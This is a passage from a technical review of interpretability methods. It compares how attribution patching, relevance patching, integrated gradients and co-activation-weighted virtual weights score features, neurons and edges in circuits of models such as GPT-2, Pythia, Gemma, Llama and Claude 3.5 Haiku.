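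| Patch | True change in output | Attribution patching | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 only | 0 | 0 | −0.17 |
| s2 only | −1.0 | 0 | −1.29 |
| Both | −1.2 | 0 | −1.46 |

RelP finds the important source but overestimates its effect. For deciding which edges to keep, an overestimate is much better than a score of zero. The ratio of output to input is the correct average slope only if the baseline is zero, and it is an approximation when the baseline is counterfactual.

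Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP against exact patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts, in which the counterfactual swapped the two names. They patched the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs in eight models. These are coarse nodes, so the test did not cover dictionary features or edges. The table gives each approximation's Pearson correlation with exact patching, rounded to two decimal places, with attribution patching first and RelP second.

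| Model | MLP outputs | Residual stream | Attention outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.20, 0.99 | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.55, 0.99 | 0.67, 0.88 | 0.96, 0.98 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.01, 0.96 | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.46, 0.97 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.51, 0.97 | 0.73, 0.90 | 0.98, 0.99 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.50, 0.95 | 0.70, 0.87 | 0.88, 0.90 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.72, 0.98 | 0.68, 0.92 | 0.93, 0.97 |
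| Qwen2-7B | 0.47, 0.62 | 0.23, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.57 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.91, 0.95 | 0.39, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.96 |

RelP has a higher correlation than attribution patching in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The most striking difference is for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, where attribution patching scores 0.006 and RelP scores 0.956. The exception is the attention outputs of GPT-2 Small, where attribution patching already scored 0.979. In the other models, the gains for attention outputs are only 0.005 to 0.032, except in GPT-2 Large and Qwen2-7B. The models with small gains had less error to correct, and the experiments did not change the gradient through the softmax.

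The results for Qwen2-7B, the largest model in the test, are much weaker. RelP's best correlation there is 0.622, so it accounts for only about 39% of the variation in the true effects. One model isn't enough to show that the method gets worse with size, but the near-perfect figures for GPT-2 may not carry over to larger models. Pearson correlation also ignores scale, so scores that were all ten times too large would still have a correlation of 1.

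Studies of SAE features have so far measured the faithfulness of circuits rather than the accuracy of individual scores. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found RelP comparable to IG in Pythia-70M. Arora and colleagues, who froze attention as well, saw a slight gain for MLP-output SAEs in Llama 3.1 8B and none for residual-stream SAEs.

RelP also takes more work, because the researcher has to choose rules to suit each architecture. No way of handling attention is fully satisfactory. If the gradient passes through the softmax, saturation can still hide an edge, and if the attention weights are frozen, the score leaves out any effect a source has by changing where a head attends.

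### What the repairs cost

The number of backward passes gives a rough comparison of the methods' costs for one pair of inputs.

| Method | Backward passes | What the main tests scored |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1 | Nodes of many kinds |
| AtP\* | 37 in a 36-layer model | Attention nodes and neurons |
| IG over activations | Up to 190 in Pythia-70M | SAE features and errors |
| EAP-IG | 5 | Edges between components |
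| EAP-GP | At least 10 | Edges between components |
| RelP | 1 | Outputs of whole sublayers, and the residual stream |

The figure for IG over activations assumes ten steps for each of Pythia-70M's 19 components (the embeddings and three in each of six layers). It would be 780 for Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. Rezaei Jafari et al. and Arora et al. compare RelP's single pass with ten for IG. This comparison counts only the steps, but Marks et al. note that the computation IG needs also grows with the model's depth.

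The number of passes doesn't translate directly into running time. On an A40 graphics card, Zhang and colleagues found the IOI circuits for GPT-2 Small in 12.6 seconds with EAP, 49.7 with EAP-IG and 232.5 with EAP-GP. All three are practical for a model this small, and EAP-GP's circuit was much more faithful than EAP-IG's for about three more minutes of computation. The extra time seems harder to justify for GPT-2 XL, where the gain on this task was under two points.

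Scoring edges between sparse features takes more compute than the table shows, because each target needs its own backward pass. For the 86-node circuit in Pythia-70M, averaging those gradients over ten steps would take up to 860 passes, compared with 86 for local gradients or RelP. RelP would therefore take the least compute of these repairs to extend to feature edges, and Arora and colleagues have already used it for edges between neurons.

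## When do activation-weighted scores mislead?

An activation-weighted score shows where a feature's activation came from on one prompt. It can mislead because people easily read more into it, for example why the model preferred one word to another, or how two features interact in general. Scores in an attribution graph can mislead in this way too, even though saturation can't hide an edge between two active features there, since the replacement model is linear between its nodes.

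### Features that are active whatever the answer

Ameisen and colleagues trace how their 18-layer research model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with *basketball*. One route in the graph starts at the words "plays" and "sport" and runs through "say a sport" features, which raise the logits of basketball, football and other sports. The other starts at features for Michael Jordan and runs through basketball features, which raise the basketball logit and lower the football one. The first route would probably look much the same if the prompt named a football player, so it explains why the model names a sport but not why it chooses basketball.

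Suppose the "say a sport" features contribute 4.0 to the basketball logit and 3.9 to the football logit, while the basketball features contribute 2.0 to the basketball logit and −1.0 to the football logit. In the graph for *basketball*, the edge from the "say a sport" features is twice as large as the edge from the basketball features. But the "say a sport" features account for only 0.1 of basketball's 3.1 lead over football, and the basketball features account for the remaining 3.0.

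To explain that lead, a researcher can trace back from the difference between the two logits. Each edge into this new target is the difference between the two original edges, so most of the "say a sport" edge cancels. But edges between earlier features still have a baseline of zero. Ameisen and colleagues often remove "boring" but necessary features, such as "this is a math problem" in addition prompts, from their simplified diagrams by hand. They suggest one could instead compare a family of similar prompts and exclude the features present on all of them.

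That rule would sometimes remove part of the explanation. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" and to the same question with "red". A "plausible properties of things" feature is active only on the first prompt, and a "discordant statements" feature only on the second. Both receive strong input from features on the word "banana", but those banana features alone don't explain why the outcomes differ. The outcomes differ because different attention heads carry the banana features' output. A banana feature's activation a stays about the same, but its weight onto a given later feature changes from w to w′, so the edges on the two prompts differ by about a(w − w′). Comparing edges across the prompts would show this change, but comparing source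 activations would not.

A gradient-based score with a counterfactual baseline would also be near zero for the banana features, because it multiplies the gradient by the change in their activation, which is small. But the gradient passes through the softmax, so the score can capture the effect of the colour features that redirected the attention.

### Features that matter because they are off

An inactive source feature has an activation of zero, so all its outgoing edges score zero. Attribution graphs normally omit inactive features, which keeps the graphs small enough to read, since a dictionary may have tens of millions of features. Omitting them assumes that only active features help explain the output.

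Ameisen and colleagues give a counterexample from their study of hallucination in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In this model, features for known entities suppress "can't answer" features. When a prompt mentions Michael Jordan, the model answers partly because the "can't answer" features are off. When a prompt mentions the invented name "Michael Batkin", nothing suppresses them. The following table uses made-up numbers to show what happens to the inhibitory edge.

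| | Michael Jordan | Michael Batkin |
|---|---|---|
| Activation of the known-entity feature | 5 | 0 |
| Its contribution to "can't answer", with a weight of −1.2 | −6 | 0 |
| All other input to "can't answer" | 4 | 4 |
| Pre-activation of "can't answer" | −2 | 4 |
| Activation of "can't answer" | 0 | 4 |

An edge that switches its target off completely can never join two active features, so the inhibitory edge is missing from both graphs. In the Jordan graph, the target is inactive, so it has no node. In the Batkin graph, the target is active but the source is inactive, so the edge scores zero.

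Ameisen and colleagues dealt with this by comparing prompts in pairs, one with a known entity and one with an unknown entity, and examining features that were active on at least one prompt in each pair. A researcher can then add the inactive "can't answer" feature to the Jordan graph, where its incoming edges of 4 and −6 explain why it is off. They expect such pairs to be important in many future analyses. But the researcher has to guess which contrast matters before choosing the second prompt, whereas attribution graphs are attractive partly because they require no hypothesis in advance.

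They also suggest looking for inactive features that are "one ablation away" from being active. This would need no second prompt, but it would take about 1,000 runs of the model for a ten-token prompt with a hundred active features per token. It would also miss some features that are suppressed redundantly. If two known-entity features each contributed −6 to "can't answer", removing either one would leave its pre-activation at −2, and it would stay off.

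A gradient-based score can find this edge, but only in one patching direction, as with the inactive plural-verb feature in the previous section. With Batkin as the clean prompt, patching in the known-entity feature's value of 5 gives a predicted change in the target of 5 × (−1.2) = −6. The true change is −4, because the target's activation can't fall below zero.

### What frozen attention leaves out

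Ameisen and colleagues report that freezing the attention patterns makes their graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts, because explaining the model's output on those prompts requires explaining why a head attended to particular tokens.

The simplest example from Ameisen and colleagues is the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with *Sally*. The graph has strong edges from "Sally" features on the earlier name to "say Sally" features and to the output. It therefore shows that the model wrote "Sally" because "Sally" was in the prompt, but leaves out the more interesting part, which is how the model picked that word out of all the others. Small transformers do this with induction heads, which find a token that followed an earlier copy of the current one, as "Sally" followed the first "Aunt". Earlier methods could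 show this mechanism in two-layer models, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graph is a step backwards in this respect.

The same thing happens with a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, where option B is 1945. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but doesn't show how the model knew that 1945 was right. The graph can miss the reason for the answer even if every edge score is accurate. Low scores can mislead too. In the acronym prompt that ends in *DAG*, the word "National" has almost no influence on the output, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by changing where heads attend.

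### Attributing attention to pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues extend attribution to the attention patterns themselves. Before the softmax, a head's match score is a product of the residual vector x_q at the position that is looking (the query) and the vector x_k at the position it might attend to (the key). If both vectors are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

x_qᵀ W_QK x_k = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ (vᵢᵀ W_QK vⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

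Here i runs over the query's features, j runs over the key's features, and W_QK is a fixed matrix for that head. Each term is an activation-weighted score with two activations instead of one. The output takes more work to read than an ordinary graph, because 100 active features at each position give 10,000 pairs for one head and one pair of positions.

For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, Kamath and colleagues found two groups of heads. At the first mention of "Sally", heads that match "first name" features with "title preceding name" features copy information from "Aunt", so that the position of "Sally" also represents the name of an aunt. At the final "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally" because they match names in general and names of aunts and uncles in particular. To test this, Kamath and colleagues scaled down the "name of aunt/uncle" features on "Sally", but only where the chosen heads used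 them to compute attention. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted typical names for aunts instead. This required intervening on roughly 3–10% of all heads, but fewer than half as many when the attention of the rest was frozen, which suggests that other heads were compensating.

In the multiple-choice example, the heads attend to option B because its tokens have "correct answer" features. How the model computed those features remains unclear, since error nodes obscure the input from other tokens. In the banana example, one set of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits and another when it doesn't. Replacing "yellow" features with a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from yes to no. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence for their original guess that the model recalled the colour of bananas and then compared it with the one in the question.

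These results fill a good part of the gap, though they cover only a handful of prompts, and the feature pairs explain a token's match score rather than its attention weight, which also depends on the scores of competing tokens. Suppose one pair of features contributes 3 to a token's match score of 4, and the only other token has a score of 1. Without that pair, the token's attention weight would fall from 0.95 to 0.5. If the other token's score were −3, the pair would still contribute 3, but removing it would lower the weight only from 0.999 to 0.98. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores at competing positions, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that matter. Their analysis of the induction example also ignores word order, which would matter if the prompt mentioned several people with titles.

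Knowing why a head attended somewhere is useful only if one also knows which edges it carried. Between distant transcoder features, the number of routes through attention grows exponentially with the number of layers. Kamath and colleagues therefore replaced the transcoders with SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and drew edges only between adjacent layers, so that each edge crosses one attention layer at most. The contribution of head h to the edge from s to t is then

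a_s a_t (v_tᵀ O_h V_h v_s) · attention_h(p_s, p_t)

where O_h V_h is the fixed matrix that the head applies to what it copies, and the last factor is its attention weight between the two positions. The price is that edges now cross MLPs again, and Kamath and colleagues compute them with gradients. They acknowledge that these attributions are no longer linear and may apply only to the prompt at hand. They also tried two designs that kept transcoders for the MLPs, but reconstruction errors built up until error nodes dominated the graphs. So far, a better account of attention has meant giving up the property that made activation-weighted edges attractive in the first place.

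Others have approached the problem differently. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) turns pairs of features into readable rules, in which one feature at an earlier position and another at the current one make an output feature more or less likely. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* looks for small subspaces in which queries and keys match, and finds some for semantic categories in large language models. Draye and colleagues instead continue training the model with a penalty on every connection between tokens, until GPT-2 uses only 0.22% of its possible attention connections and OLMo-7B uses 0.44%, with almost no increase in loss. Fewer heads then carry each edge between features, so it is easier to identify the ones responsible. But the resulting graph describes the retrained model, and the original may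 have done the same task differently.

### Large weights that do nothing

An attribution graph covers one prompt. Virtual weights are the same on every prompt, so they could be used to describe a model's behaviour in general, but they suffer from interference. Millions of features share a residual stream with only thousands of dimensions, so their directions have to overlap, and the overlaps produce weights between unrelated features.

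Some of these accidental weights will be large. Two random unit vectors in a 1,000-dimensional space typically have a dot product of about 0.03 in magnitude, but the largest dot product between one encoder vector and ten million random decoder vectors will be around 0.17. Trained features aren't random, but a feature with that many possible sources can easily have some large weights by chance.

Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the largest virtual weights of a "say a game name" feature connected it to features that were hard to interpret or had no clear relation to games. Similarly, in their larger sample, a sizable share of even the most extreme positive weights joined features that were never active together. They call this evidence suggestive but not conclusive, because even 150 million tokens could miss the rare text on which a weight is used.

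Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) provide firmer evidence in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They trained a one-layer transformer that can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", predicting a final "E" after the token "IN". On the direct path from input token to output, the largest weight from "IN" promotes the token "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight can only make the model's predictions worse. Both ends of this weight are ordinary tokens, so a badly trained dictionary can't be the cause.

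A cutoff on size doesn't cleanly separate useful weights from interference. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, forced 128 features into 16 dimensions and found that the useful and accidental weights overlapped in size. They write that avoiding interference was the main reason for studying attribution graphs instead of global weights. On a single prompt, a weight from an inactive source contributes nothing, so multiplying by the activation removes much of the interference.

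### Reweighting by co-activation

The two averages in the earlier comparison of scores extend that idea to many prompts. Let V_ij be the virtual weight from source i to target j. Expected residual attribution (ERA), which Dunefsky and colleagues also computed, and its target-weighted version (TWERA) are

ERA = E[1(a_j > 0) a_i] · V_ij

TWERA = (E[a_i a_j] / E[a_j]) · V_ij

where 1(a_j > 0) is 1 if the target is active and 0 otherwise. TWERA favours tokens on which the target is strongly active because weak activations often have mixed meanings. Dividing by E[a_j] also means that a rarely active target doesn't get small scores just for being rare.

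The table shows an example dataset of four tokens, on which the target's activations are 4, 1, 0 and 0. Other inputs not shown contribute the rest of the target's activation.

| Source | Activations on the four tokens | V | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0, 0, 3, 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Helpful | 3, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Always on | 40, 40, 40, 40 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Suppressor | 0, 0, 0, 2 | −3.0 | 0 | 0 |

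For the helpful source, E[a_i a_j] is (12 + 1)/4 = 3.25 and E[a_j] is 5/4 = 1.25. Their ratio is 2.6, so the TWERA is 2.6 × 0.5 = 1.3.

Both averages remove the unrelated source, although it has the largest positive weight. Similarly, when Ameisen and colleagues sorted the connections of the "say a game name" feature by TWERA, many unrelated concepts dropped out of the top of the list, while the two clearest connections, another "say a game name" feature and one for Ultimate frisbee, stayed.

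The last two rows of the table correspond to objections that Ameisen and colleagues raise themselves. One is that co-activation can move a connection with a tiny virtual weight to the top of the list almost by itself. The always-on source ranks first under both averages, although its weight is only a fortieth of the unrelated source's. This is the same problem as with the "say a sport" features, but across a whole dataset.

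The other problem is that these scores can miss inhibition. The suppressor scores zero because it switches the target off completely, so the two are never active together. Co-activation alone can't distinguish it from the unrelated source. A "can't answer" feature would lose its links to known entities in this way. Weaker inhibition, which lowers a feature's activation without switching it off, gets a negative score, but the score depends on how active the target remains.

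*Circuit Insights* adds that TWERA depends on the dataset used to compute the averages. A dataset of code and one of novels could give the same two features different scores, although the weight between them is fixed. Both averages also leave out what attention carries between features. In the one-layer model of Turner and colleagues, this omission makes the direct weights into one feature misleading. The feature is active on line breaks in code, yet its largest positive weights come from token positions. Attention supplies a second input from position that almost exactly cancels the first, leaving a roughly constant sum.

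### Measuring what a weight does

A more direct way to identify interference is to remove a weight and see what changes. Turner and colleagues measure a weight's *helpfulness* as the average rise in the model's loss when they remove it, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. This is expensive, so they also use a cheaper measure, *effectiveness*, which estimates how far the weight moves the output probabilities in either direction. For a weight w from a source with activation s to an output token with probability p,

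effectiveness = ½ w² · E[s² p(1 − p)]

If the source has an activation of 1, a weight of 2 onto a token with a probability of 0.0001 has an effectiveness of about 0.0002. A weight of 0.5 onto a token with a probability of 0.3 has an effectiveness of about 0.026, over 100 times as much. The weight from "IN" to "utions" falls down the ranking for the same reason, scoring about a thousandth as much as the most effective weights from "IN", while "E" rises to second place, behind "T".

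Turner and colleagues also repair the treatment of inhibition for weights from input tokens to features. Instead of multiplying the source's activation by the weight, they recompute the target's activation without that contribution:

Δf = f − JumpReLU(f_pre − s w)

JumpReLU, the transcoder's activation function, outputs zero below a threshold and leaves larger values unchanged. The same calculation would work between two features. In the "can't answer" example, the pre-activation f_pre is −2 and the known-entity feature contributes −6. Without that contribution, the pre-activation would be 4, so Δf is 0 − 4 = −4 (assuming a threshold below 4). The ERA score for this token is zero. For the line-break feature, the recomputed score highlights negative weights from other whitespace tokens, which keep the feature from activating in the wrong places.

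The virtual weights that score highest on effectiveness are nearly all helpful, but helpful and harmful ones mix in the middle of the range. Turner and colleagues could delete the least effective 70% of the weights and raise the loss by only 0.01 nats, from about 3.4. Deleting 85% raised it by 0.07 nats. But a model with 2.9 million parameters has about 331 million virtual weights, so the remaining 30% is still around 99 million. They conclude that better features are needed, rather than better ways to score the weights between them, and report that effectiveness usually gives results close to those of expected attribution. They also say that their measures don't scale well to the largest models, where averages that take less compute, such as ERA and TWERA, may remain useful.

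### Fewer features, or fewer connections

Another solution is to study fewer features at once. Ameisen and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99, kept only the features that were active on at least 10 of these prompts, and read the raw virtual weights between them. For the smaller research model, they provide a map of 2,931 features. A dictionary of ten million features has about 12 million times as many possible pairs, so the restriction makes accidental weights much less likely. It also keeps the sign and size of every weight, so a suppressor within the domain doesn't disappear as it does under TWERA.

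Most of the remaining connections made sense. Features for the individual numbers feed "lookup table" features, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Those in turn feed features for sums that end in 5. The middle step is necessary because a feature's pre-activation is a sum of separate inputs from the two numbers. If h(x, y) is the pre-activation for x + y, then

h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4)

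Suppose a feature's input is the sum of one contribution from each number, and the feature is active when that input is above zero. Its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 then have the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both totals add the same four contributions. If the feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, that total is positive, so the feature must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which don't equal 5. Such a feature therefore can't detect "the sum is 5" from the two numbers in a single step. The virtual weights show how the model overcomes this limitation.

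Addition is an unusually easy case because researchers can list every input and plot exactly when each feature is active. Even so, Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled several features when they relied on ordinary text examples, and at first took the feature for 6 plus 9 to be one for sums ending in 5. Deciding which features belong to a domain such as refusing harmful requests is much harder. The team's global weights gave sensible results in that domain, where general "harmful requests" features received input from features for specific kinds of harm, but the team found most global connections hard to understand.

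*Circuit Insights* keeps the whole dictionary but uses only the weights onto a feature that are statistical outliers. Its WeightLens method collects the tokens with those weights, along with tokens that describe strongly connected earlier features. It then runs each token through the model by itself and keeps those that activate the feature. This check is necessary because a token can have a large weight onto a feature without activating it. For one Gemma-2-2B feature that is active on the word "all", the tokens with the largest weights are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", and none of them activates it. The method found a valid description for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 Small, but only 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. Many of the other features respond to context, which a single token can't provide. One such feature is active in Python plotting code and has a strong connection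 from a feature for "plots" and "plotted", but those words alone don't activate it.

Training can also make the connections sparse. Turner and colleagues describe cross-layer transcoders with a mask over their virtual weights, so that each feature depends on only a few earlier ones. Training adjusts the mask along with the features and penalises every connection it keeps, so no one has to choose a cutoff afterwards. A connection stays if it helps reproduce the original model's activations, so in principle a useful inhibitory weight can stay even if its two features are never active together.

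The mask needs an entry for every pair of features, which is impractical for a dictionary of millions of features without some way to rule out most pairs first. In early experiments on Pythia-70M, reconstruction got worse as the number of connections fell, and a typical feature in the version examined most closely still had about 100 connections. Many features also stopped activating during training, as they did in ordinary dictionaries trained the same way, so it is too early to judge the approach. Sparse connections can also be wrong. Turner and colleagues cite a replication of work on transformers with mostly zero weights, in which the circuits were small and easy to interpret but didn't always match the model's computation.

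## Which circuits do the scores recover on the same task?

Saturation, frozen attention and always-active features can all distort an edge score. To measure how much the finished circuits differ, researchers hold the behaviour fixed and change the method. None of the comparisons in this section ranks the edges between the same dictionary features by both a gradient through the original model and an activation-weighted score. Most score nodes. Of those that score edges, one uses neurons and whole components, and another uses SAE features but compares gradients with ablation.

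### Four kinds of agreement sentence

Subject–verb agreement is the most studied test case. Marks and colleagues use pairs of inputs that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, and the model has to predict the matching verb.

| Sentence type | Example | Correct verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like |
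| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have |

In the third example, a model that simply matched the nearest noun would choose *do*, because "managers" is plural.

Marks and colleagues scored SAE features and error terms with integrated gradients (IG), kept the nodes above a cutoff, and measured faithfulness on held-out pairs. About 100 nodes explained most of the behaviour in Pythia-70M, and about 500 in Gemma-2-2B. They then repeated the procedure with neurons (their term for single coordinates of the model's activation vectors). Explaining half of the behaviour took around 1,500 neurons in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma.

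The comparison favours features in one respect, because an error term counts as one node even though it is a whole vector. When Marks and colleagues removed the error nodes in the residual stream, performance fell severely. Removing only the error nodes for attention and MLP outputs reduced performance less.

The evaluation also left out the first third of each circuit. Features in early layers tend to respond to particular words, and the held-out sentences contain different words from those used to find the circuit. This exclusion is reasonable, but attribution patching is least accurate in the early layers, so the test gives little evidence of how much using IG there improved the circuits.

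Features with high node scores were easier for people to interpret. On agreement across a relative clause, raters gave the 30 top-scoring features an average interpretability rating of 62.3 out of 100, compared with 52.8 for random features. Top-scoring neurons averaged 30.2, compared with 32.6 for random neurons. The raters were machine learning researchers with an interest in AI safety, so other people might have given different ratings.

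### Two pathways and a faithfulness of 0.21

Marks and colleagues studied subject-verb agreement across a relative clause, using inputs such as "The girl that the teacher sees". They labelled small circuits by hand, with 86 nodes in Pythia-70M and 223 in Gemma-2-2B, and described two pathways in both models.

In the first pathway, features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural, and later features promote verb forms that match. The second pathway starts the same way but also has features that detect where the relative clause begins and ends. Attention then moves the subject's number from earlier in the sentence to the clause's last token, which helps the model choose the verb.

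Gemma has an additional kind of feature, which tracks whether a noun phrase is singular or plural until the phrase ends. One such feature is active throughout phrases with a plural main noun, except on a singular phrase inside them.

The circuits for relative clauses and prepositional phrases share over 85% of their features in each model, and many of the shared features detect both constructions. So much overlap between circuits for different grammatical constructions would be surprising if the scores' rankings were mostly noise. The overlap with the other two sentence types is smaller.

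Both hand-labelled circuits have a faithfulness of only 0.21, so the two pathways account for about a fifth of the behaviour. This seems to conflict with the finding that 100 nodes explain most of what Pythia does. The discrepancy probably arises partly because the 100-node figure is an average over four sentence types and leaves out the early part of the circuit.

The edges play no part in the faithfulness figure either, so the claim that one feature feeds another remains untested here.

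### The same features, scored with relevance patching

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues kept the model (Pythia-70M), the SAEs and the evaluation, but changed how they computed the node scores. They compared ten-step IG with relevance patching (RelP), which replaces some of the gradients with fixed coefficients. They used three of the sentence types, leaving out simple agreement.

Complete feature circuits from the two methods were about equally faithful at each size. RelP did better on neurons, and on feature circuits without the error nodes for attention and MLP outputs. One possible explanation is that error nodes carry part of the behaviour in either circuit, which hides differences in how well the methods rank features.

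The methods can find different circuits that are equally faithful. If two features do the same job, one method might keep the first and the other the second, with the same effect on the output. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compare faithfulness and completeness, and neither measure would detect this difference.

### Which neurons, and which gradients?

Arora and colleagues ran a similar comparison on all four sentence types in Llama 3.1 8B, which is more than 100 times the size of Pythia-70M. They scored nodes on the training pairs and tested the circuits on 40 held-out pairs.

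An MLP computes a set of hidden activations, then multiplies them by a matrix to get its output. Arora and colleagues found that circuits built from the hidden activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from coordinates of the output, and they found a similar difference in Gemma-2-2B. They suggest that this is because the MLP's nonlinearity acts on each hidden neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with single neurons, whereas nothing encourages them to line up with single output coordinates. The large gap that Marks and colleagues found between features and neurons may therefore be due in large part to the kind of neuron they used.

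With IG, circuits of hidden neurons in Llama were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. RelP closed this gap, reaching almost perfect faithfulness and completeness with around 200 neurons. A researcher using only IG might have concluded that a circuit this small required SAE features, so the choice of score affects conclusions about features as well as the ranking of nodes.

Both methods used the same data, candidate nodes and final test, which was run on the original model. But RelP makes several changes at once, and the experiment can't show which mattered most. This version of RelP also includes frozen attention and the half rule for gated MLPs, two rules that the Pythia tests didn't use.

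Arora and colleagues also tried the methods without counterfactual inputs. The baseline is then zero, which turns a neuron's RelP score into an activation-weighted score whose target is the output metric. IG with the same baseline averages gradients through the original model, so this is a fairly direct comparison of the two approaches on nodes. RelP again needed fewer neurons to reach a given faithfulness. It also did better when Arora and colleagues tested circuits by setting the excluded nodes to zero instead of their mean.

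The metric was still the difference between the logits of two verb forms. With a zero baseline, a neuron that is active for both singular and plural subjects can get a nonzero score, but it still scores zero if it raises both logits equally. The result might not carry over to a search that starts from a single logit.

### Choosing edges between 1,000 neurons

Arora and colleagues then compared edge scores. They started with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and ranked the connections between them by attribution flow, the edge score that takes account of the target's effect on the output. They tested three versions:

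- IG over inputs, with ten steps
- RelP with the total effect of the source on the target
- RelP with only the direct effect, which they obtained by blocking gradients through the MLP layers in between

They kept the edges with the largest absolute scores and removed any neuron that had lost all its incoming or all its outgoing edges. They then set the removed neurons to their mean activations and measured faithfulness and completeness as before. Direct-effect RelP did best, passing 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 edges.

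Arora and colleagues describe this as 10% of the candidates, which is correct if the candidates are all ordered pairs of the 1,000 neurons, about a million in total. But edges run in only one direction, and Arora and colleagues count at most 500,000 possible edges, so 20% or more would be a better description.

They don't test why direct effects work better than total effects, but double counting is a likely reason. Suppose ten neurons form a chain in which each affects only the next, giving nine direct edges. With total effects, every neuron has an edge to every later one, which makes 45 edges, and 36 of them repeat routes that the nine direct edges already cover. If all the links are equally strong, a limit of 45 edges fits one such chain with total effects and five with direct effects.

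One likely reason direct-effect RelP also beats IG over inputs is that IG over inputs runs the model on blends of two inputs, or of an input and a baseline. A neuron's slope on a blend may not match its slope on the real sentence, where the edge is supposed to apply.

The other is that IG over inputs averages the gradients first and multiplies by the overall change in activation afterwards. Arora and colleagues call this a misspecified version of an older method called conductance, which multiplies each gradient by the change in activation at that step:

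conductance(y) ≈ Σᵢ ∂F/∂y (at step i) · (yᵢ − yᵢ₋₁)

Averaging first and conductance agree if the activation changes at a steady rate. In the earlier example, where the activation is u = x² and the metric is u², averaging first gives 2/3 with many steps, whereas conductance gives the correct answer of 1.

Direct-effect RelP differs from IG in more than its gradient rule. Arora and colleagues mention blocking the intermediate MLP layers only for direct-effect RelP, so the IG edges appear to be total effects. The fairest test of the gradient rule would then be to compare IG with total-effect RelP, but they emphasise that direct-effect RelP outperforms both.

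A more serious problem is that the final test removes neurons, not edges. If someone kept a random tenth of all edges, a neuron with 100 possible incoming edges would have a 0.9¹⁰⁰ chance of losing them all, or about 1 in 38,000. Random selection would therefore keep nearly all of the 1,000 neurons, when about 200 well-chosen ones are enough for almost perfect faithfulness. A random tenth of the edges could well pass 80% too, but the comparison doesn't include a random baseline.

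The ranking of the three methods is more informative than the 80% figure, especially at small budgets, where many neurons lose all their edges. Even at small budgets, a method can do better by spreading its edges over more neurons, as direct effects do in the chain example. The experiment supports using direct effects to keep useful neurons with few edges, but it provides much less evidence that the edges are correct.

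### Edges between whole components

RelP's advantage mostly disappears for larger parts of the model. Arora and colleagues also tested it on edges between the attention heads and MLPs of Llama 3.1, using the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a public set of tasks for comparing such methods. The benchmark measures how far a circuit's faithfulness is from 1, averaged over circuits of different sizes, so lower scores are better.

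| Method | IOI | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | Easier science questions | Harder science questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG over inputs | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| EAP-IG over activations | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Random | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

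Plain EAP, which uses an ordinary local gradient, has the same average as RelP. RelP does better on the harder science questions but worse on the easier ones and on multiple choice. Arora and colleagues report only the best of several RelP variants, which gives RelP a slight advantage. Every gradient method is close to perfect on the first two tasks, so those tasks can't distinguish the methods.

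These results are compatible with the ones for neurons, because a local gradient can be good enough to rank the heads and MLPs in a few dozen layers but too noisy to rank hundreds of thousands of neurons. Together, the results show that a method's success on components is poor evidence of how well it will work on features, and vice versa.

### Ranking the features of a cross-layer transcoder

The comparisons so far used SAE features, neurons or components. Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, instead ranked the features of cross-layer transcoders, the dictionaries that many attribution graphs use. They tested Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B on the name-completion task, IOI, and on a task involving docstrings, the descriptions that programmers write inside Python functions.

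On an average prompt, 4,188 feature nodes are active in Llama and 5,190 in Gemma, counting a feature once for each token position where it is active. Chen and colleagues used each method to choose a fixed number of these nodes to keep, from 50 to 800. They ran the replacement model with only those nodes and measured the KL divergence (lower is better) between its predictions and the original model's at the last token.

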